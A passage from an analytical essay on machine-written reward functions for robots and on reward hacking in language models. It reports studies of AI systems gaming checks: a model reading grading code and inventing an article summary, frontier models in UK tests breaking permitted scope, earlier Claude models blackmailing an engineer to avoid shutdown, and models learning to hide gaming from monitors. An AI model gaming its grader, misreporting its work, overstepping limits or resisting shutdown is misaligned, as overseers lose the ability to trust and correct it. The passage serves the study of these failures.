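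The limits on contact and time off the track played no part in choosing rewards, so they work as a held-out check. Agents trained with a visual judge and no person mostly failed it. The check measures the final agents' behavior but doesn't follow individual exploits, such as a shortcut, from round to round. All the comments came from one person, who knew the project well.

The judge, GPT-4.1, relied more on driving data than on video. Its choices matched people's on 74% of pairs when it had both, 71% with the data alone and 63% with the video alone, where guessing would give 50%. People, who saw only the video, agreed with one another on 79% of pairs. Ma and colleagues take the 63% as a sign of how far vision models lagged behind people.

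### What the camera leaves out

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the visual judge scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People discovered this by inspecting the clips, and the team rendered them again. The study's human raters could flag a clip as impossible to judge, and they did so 13 times. The prompt that Lee and colleagues print for GPT-5 allows only success, partial success or failure, with no option for an outcome that the video doesn't show.

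Short events are easy to miss even from a good angle. The judge in the BIRD study received 20 evenly spaced frames from each recording, or about one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. A violent shove lasting ten steps would appear in the frames from a single recording about one time in five, and in those from at least one of three recordings about half the time.

Force doesn't appear in any frame, and speed is hard to estimate from still pictures. The BIRD paper recommends giving the judge such quantities directly, as its method ERA-U does with simulator states. This should help only with the quantities someone thinks to include, a limit that numeric reflection also had. The paper's judge was also least accurate on high-scoring policies, so its ranking gets less reliable as the search finds policies that score higher.

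Policies can also learn to look successful on camera without doing the task. Luo and colleagues found this when they trained a drawer-opening policy directly on the scores of Robometer, a visual reward model that also rewarded opening the wrong drawer. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In Luo and colleagues' tests, 89% of wrong-drawer attempts passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes.

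A revision loop puts less pressure on the judge because no policy is trained on its scores. The Reward Design Agent chooses among 40 humanoid policies, while each of Luo's training runs collects thousands of scored attempts. Some pressure remains, since each criticism is turned into reward code that the next policy maximises. Once the humanoid's hands appear to be on the box, nothing visible would prompt GPT-5 to request another change, even if the robot is moving the box with its chest.

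### A test for visual repair

Visual revision is most likely to work when the fault is visible for most of the episode, the instruction rules it out, and the simulator provides a quantity that a new reward term can use. The torso push meets all three conditions. A force of three kilonewtons on a patient's arm does not meet the first, because the arm looks much the same under a light touch. The loop also has to accept lower fitness when the repair slows the robot, as it did for the humanoid that people preferred.

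The package task would suit an experiment. Engineers would start from the reward that led the robot to throw the package. Before the search, they would choose measures to withhold from both the reward-writing model and the judge, such as the peak force on the package, its top speed and the share of the push that passes through the hands. They would then run several searches with video feedback and several with training statistics alone, using the same number of candidates, and train new policies on each final reward.

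A repair would count as confirmed only if the held-out measures stayed within preset limits in most of the new training runs, and did so more often than in the searches without video. The old throwing policy should also earn clearly less than the new policy under the new reward. If GPT-4.1's rating rises while the peak force stays high, the revision has only produced a motion that looks like a gentle push.

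## What the robot cases show about automated objective design

The robot cases suggest a general argument about letting machines design objectives. It has four premises:

1. A revision loop selects and corrects machine-written rewards only through the fitness and feedback it supplies.
2. Search finds behaviour that scores well but that people would reject, if that behaviour is easier to reach than the intended one.
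3. The reward-writing model can't correct a fault that its feedback leaves out.
4. Stronger search widens the gap between the score and what people want.

Automation therefore moves the specification problem from the reward to the fitness function rather than removing it. This holds even without the further claim that stronger search makes the problem worse as the tools improve.

### What the reward-writing model already knows

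Language models learn from text about how people walk, carry boxes and care for patients, so some of their information about what people want comes from outside the loop. GPT-4 drew on this knowledge when it turned DrEureka's safety instruction into a reward that kept a real robot upright, although the instruction already listed most of the requirements.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot without any feedback. The prompt left out the benchmark's own reward and included only two constants, for standing height and walking speed, and four functions for reading the robot's state. The model correctly based its reward on forward speed, upright posture and torso height. But the reward penalised the robot for walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, which the task doesn't treat as mistakes, and rewarded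 it for not walking.

Penalizing speed is arguably closer to the ordinary meaning of "walk" than giving full reward for a sprint. But rewarding a robot for not walking is a plain mistake, and a single round of training would probably have revealed it. So the model identified roughly the right factors but still needed feedback to get the formula right.

Selection can remove a requirement that the model adds from its own knowledge. Suppose the model includes a penalty for hard landings in 95% of its drafts without being asked, but the penalty slows the robot slightly and the fitness is speed. In a search over 80 independent drafts, there is about a 98% chance that at least one lacks the penalty. If the drafts without it score higher, the search keeps one of them, so the final reward almost always lacks the penalty. Raising the 95% to 99.9%, perhaps with an explicit instruction, would keep the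 penalty in about 92% of searches.

Real drafts differ in many other ways, so selection is less strict than in this example. However, the example refines the claim about feedback. A model can add a requirement that its feedback omits, but the loop doesn't ensure that the requirement is kept or show whether it worked. Eureka's reward for the Go1 included a smoothness term that nobody had asked for, and the simulated robot still dragged its hip along the floor.

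### Exploits within easy reach

Search finds unwanted behaviour only where that behaviour earns a high score and training can reach it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often this happens. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and checked the true reward, which they knew because they had defined it. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies.

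| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the on-ramp | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern fits the robot evidence. Rewards that weighted the right quantities badly did less harm than rewards that measured the wrong quantity. HumanoidBench's walking reward is an example of the second kind, since it measures height and speed but not steps.

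In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the player's plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Policies with larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy and true rewards rose together. Some policies still found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which earns the proxy reward without any flying.

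Some exploits may also be too rare to turn up during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models against a grader with known biases. In two settings, no reward hacking appeared. The paper hypothesises that the behaviour the grader favoured was rare in those domains, and that much longer training might still have found it. Where hacking did appear, the time it took to start varied widely.

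### What stronger search widens

"Stronger search" can mean a more capable policy, more candidate rewards, or a more capable reward-writing model, and the evidence differs for each.

The best evidence concerns the policy. In the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, small networks learned to let cars merge onto the highway by slightly slowing the other traffic. Only larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. The true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues call such drops phase transitions and found them for four of the nine proxies.

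For the number of candidates, a simple model shows that a widening gap can mean two things. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the highest score out of $n$ candidates gives, on average,

$$\text{quality of the winner} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{error of the winner} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}},$$

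where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, about 1.42 for 8 candidates and 2.43 for 80. More search widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still improves.

Now suppose that one candidate in 50 trains an exploit that beats every other score but has a true quality of −2.

| Candidates | Chance of an exploit | Winner's quality without exploits | Winner's quality with exploits |
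|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 80% | 1.7 | −1.3 |

When the candidates include rare exploits, more search makes the result worse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* varied the number of candidates but measured only task success, so its results can't show which of these situations applies to robots.

There is least evidence about stronger reward-writing models. The BIRD researchers expect them to widen the gap between score and naturalness because language models are "aggressive reward seekers", but they tested only one such model. A more capable designer should also better understand what people leave unsaid, which could narrow the gap. A direct test would compare increasingly capable designers using the same fitness and track a measure that none of them receives.

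Newer evidence comes from language models that perform tasks rather than write rewards. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to find a rule that explains which trains go east, based on the colours and other attributes of each train's cars. An example is "it carries a red car". The checking program tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

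GPT-5-mini used none of these shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. This fits the claim that search finds exploits more often when the intended solution is harder to reach.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found a weaker effect across eight varied settings. All six models they tested at different levels of reasoning effort gamed their specifications more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. So extra search often makes gaming more common, but it can also let a model reconsider.

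### The human baseline

Human designers also write faulty rewards, so faults in machine-written rewards are not in themselves a reason to return to hand-written ones. In the grid-world experiment of Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts wrote a reward that worked when food and water were close together, but only 47% wrote one that worked when they were in opposite corners. The simulator picked new positions each time an expert trained an agent, and experts tried only about four rewards in their one-hour session. Many may therefore never have seen the hardest layout, and people, like language models, struggle to correct a fault that doesn't appear in their feedback.

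The same experiment also gives a reason to automate reward design. The task's true measure, or fitness, is the number of steps without hunger. It can be written in one line, and every available algorithm could learn from it directly. Yet 97% of the experts added guidance of their own, and more than half of the final rewards were wrong. If the fitness is easy to state correctly, it helps to have people write only the fitness and let a machine search for the reward.

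For other tasks, such as racing with good sportsmanship, the fitness function is no easier to write than the reward, so moving the specification problem from the reward to the fitness function doesn't help by itself.

Published comparisons don't settle whether people or machines design better rewards, because the human baseline is often a reward that somebody wrote once for general use. Lee and colleagues, for instance, treat the rewards that ship with their benchmarks as representing expert human effort, but only the machine-written rewards went through several rounds of revision for the task and learning algorithm at hand.

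That difference matters because a reward that suits one algorithm may not suit another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07. A standard algorithm achieved about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training with one expert's early reward, but about 1,000 with the reward that expert finally submitted.

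The Gran Turismo study by Ma and colleagues has a tougher human baseline, since specialists and game designers had refined the reward for GT Sophy over a long period. However, finding the few agents that beat GT Sophy took much more training. A full GT Sophy run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and the 20 shorter runs in a search add up to roughly four times as much training. The comparison also leaves out some human preparation, such as naming and commenting the variables that the language model would read.

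Whether a person or a model writes the better reward can also depend on the task. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), where the rewards train agents to build game levels, human-written rewards did better in two scenarios with several conditions to balance, and machine-written ones did better in two that mainly involved spatial layout. The paper recommends having a model draft the reward and a person refine it.

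*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes a more careful comparison for tasks with several cooperating agents. It would use ten training runs per condition, record human hours alongside calls to the language model, and include new variants of each task in case the model was trained on the public ones. New variants matter for robots too, since the BIRD researchers warn that their public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data. The proposed experiment would still take its human-written rewards from published work. A fairer one would give engineers and models the same task description, simulator code and number of training runs, then judge both by a measure withheld from them.

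### Safeguards that language models may lack

The argument about robots also matters for language models, because developers train them by reinforcement learning too, often with another model as the grader. A survey of reward hacking in large models by Wang and colleagues offers an explanation that fits both settings. Scoring compresses a complex set of goals into one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score, and training then pushes towards whichever is easiest to produce. A valid proof and an invented one can get the same score from a grader that checks only the final answer, much as a kettle's fitness is the same whether or not it pours.

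Robot engineers have some advantages, though. They can usually see an exploit and can test the policy on a real machine. A typical robot policy is also not aware of being evaluated.

An exploit in a long coding transcript is much harder to see than a robot's flailing arm. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested detectors on 517 transcripts of programming work, about half of which contained a reward hack. On a score that balances missed hacks against false alarms, the best detector, GPT-5.2, got 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare. Models did worst when spotting the hack required understanding what the code was for, while people did well on these cases. Stronger models have appeared since, but the hacks in new transcripts may also be harder to find.

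Helff and colleagues found that some models took a shortcut by writing a rule that looked general but listed a train's individual cars by name. A program that checks only the form of the answer would accept such a rule.

Their puzzles do have a good independent test, which is to rename every train and car. An answer that states a real rule still works after the renaming, but one that only lists names fails. They trained two copies of the same model, one against the original checker and one against a checker that used renamed trains, and only the copy trained against the original checker learned to take shortcuts. This is a clear case of a better objective preventing an exploit, and it took little effort because the researchers knew which changes shouldn't affect a correct answer.

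Creative writing and counselling have no such test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied both with a method much like a robot's revision loop. While a language model trains on a learned reward, another model reads its responses, looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. Training on the learned reward alone kept raising the score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the benchmark results improved.

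The external benchmarks serve as a held-out check, so this is better evidence of repair than most robot studies offer. It is also evidence that a model can find faults its score doesn't show, if it can read the behaviour itself. A benchmark average could still hide an exploit that the penalties missed. The choice of benchmark also matters, because in the rubric experiments hacking lowered ability on the kind of task the models had trained on, but some of those models lost almost nothing on a general benchmark. Checking them only on that benchmark would have missed the damage.

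Language models can also reason about how they will be graded. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model gamed its specifications 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was larger in coding tasks (301%) than in others (43%). Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

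In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in tests of hacking skill. AISI counted it as cheating when a model left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. No prompt encouraged cheating. All five leading models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out. Tests that ask a model to break into systems may lead to more rule-breaking than ordinary work does, but these models didn't misunderstand the rules.

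Robot cases and language-model cases already overlap. The language model that put a whole fish in the pan for partial credit was controlling a simulated robot, and it had guessed what the success check tested. A reward-writing model can also reason about the fitness measure used to evaluate its rewards, even if the policy it trains cannot.

One response is to detect gaming and penalise it, but *SimHack* (2026) warns that building a monitor into the reward may teach models to hide gaming from it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tried to prepare for this by training the detector against a model rewarded for evading it. In one open model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of coding answers that gamed their tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the detector, the share rose only to 18.4%.

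Gaming also carried over between tasks. A model trained only to game coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, meaning that it more often agreed with users when they were wrong. But a detector trained on one kind of gaming also helped suppress other kinds.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic's work on its Claude models offers a close parallel to repair and concealment. Some earlier models had taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three such scenarios and used an automated audit to cover a much broader range of behaviour.

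| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like those in the test lowered the misbehaviour rate measured by the test, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model much safer. The test rate corresponds to the measure that a robot design loop optimizes, and the audits correspond to a held-out check.

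The advice data generalised further. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and Claude only explains what would be right, so they differ a lot from the test. But training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well in the scenarios as training on 85 million tokens of cases similar to the scenarios, and the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the rate rose to 19%.

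Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a related effect. They trained models first on documents about a written statement of how a model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

A controller that turns joint angles into torques can't learn from an explanation, so these results don't transfer directly to robot policies. They may apply to the model that writes the reward. If an engineer explained why hard landings matter, instead of only asking for a penalty on them, the model might also penalize kinds of damage the engineer didn't mention. Whether this works for rewards is an open question, and selection by fitness could still discard the terms that the explanation led the model to add.

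Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game rewards if its training environments encouraged it, so teaching a model better principles doesn't remove the need for a better objective.

### A pessimistic and an optimistic reading

One reason for pessimism is that all the convincing repairs relied on a measure from outside the loop. Helff and colleagues could rename the trains, Baldo and colleagues had external benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues had a separate audit. Such measures are easy to find for logic puzzles and simulated drawers, but much harder to find for counselling or scientific research, where the model that grades the work may misread the goal in the same way as the model that set the task. If gaming also appears as suddenly as it did in the traffic simulation, tests on weaker systems will give little warning. And a system that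 recognises the rules of its evaluation could behave well only when it predicts that its behaviour will be checked.

An optimist can accept most of this and reply that outside measures are improving too. A fitness function is usually much shorter than the rewards it selects, so people have less to inspect. Once an exploit is known, engineers can test for it in every later system. Models can help find exploits, as they did when they wrote penalties for habits that the learned reward had encouraged. More capable designers should also know more about what people leave unsaid, and the experiments with Claude suggest that developers can strengthen that knowledge. People also make mistakes when they write objectives themselves, and many experts failed to specify a task on a four-by-four grid.

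Both readings fit the robot evidence, because it contains both kinds of objective. Anyone can check whether a drawer is open, and a machine that searches for ways to open it saves engineers a lot of work. But even a very good search cannot account for the force on a patient's arm until someone decides to measure it.
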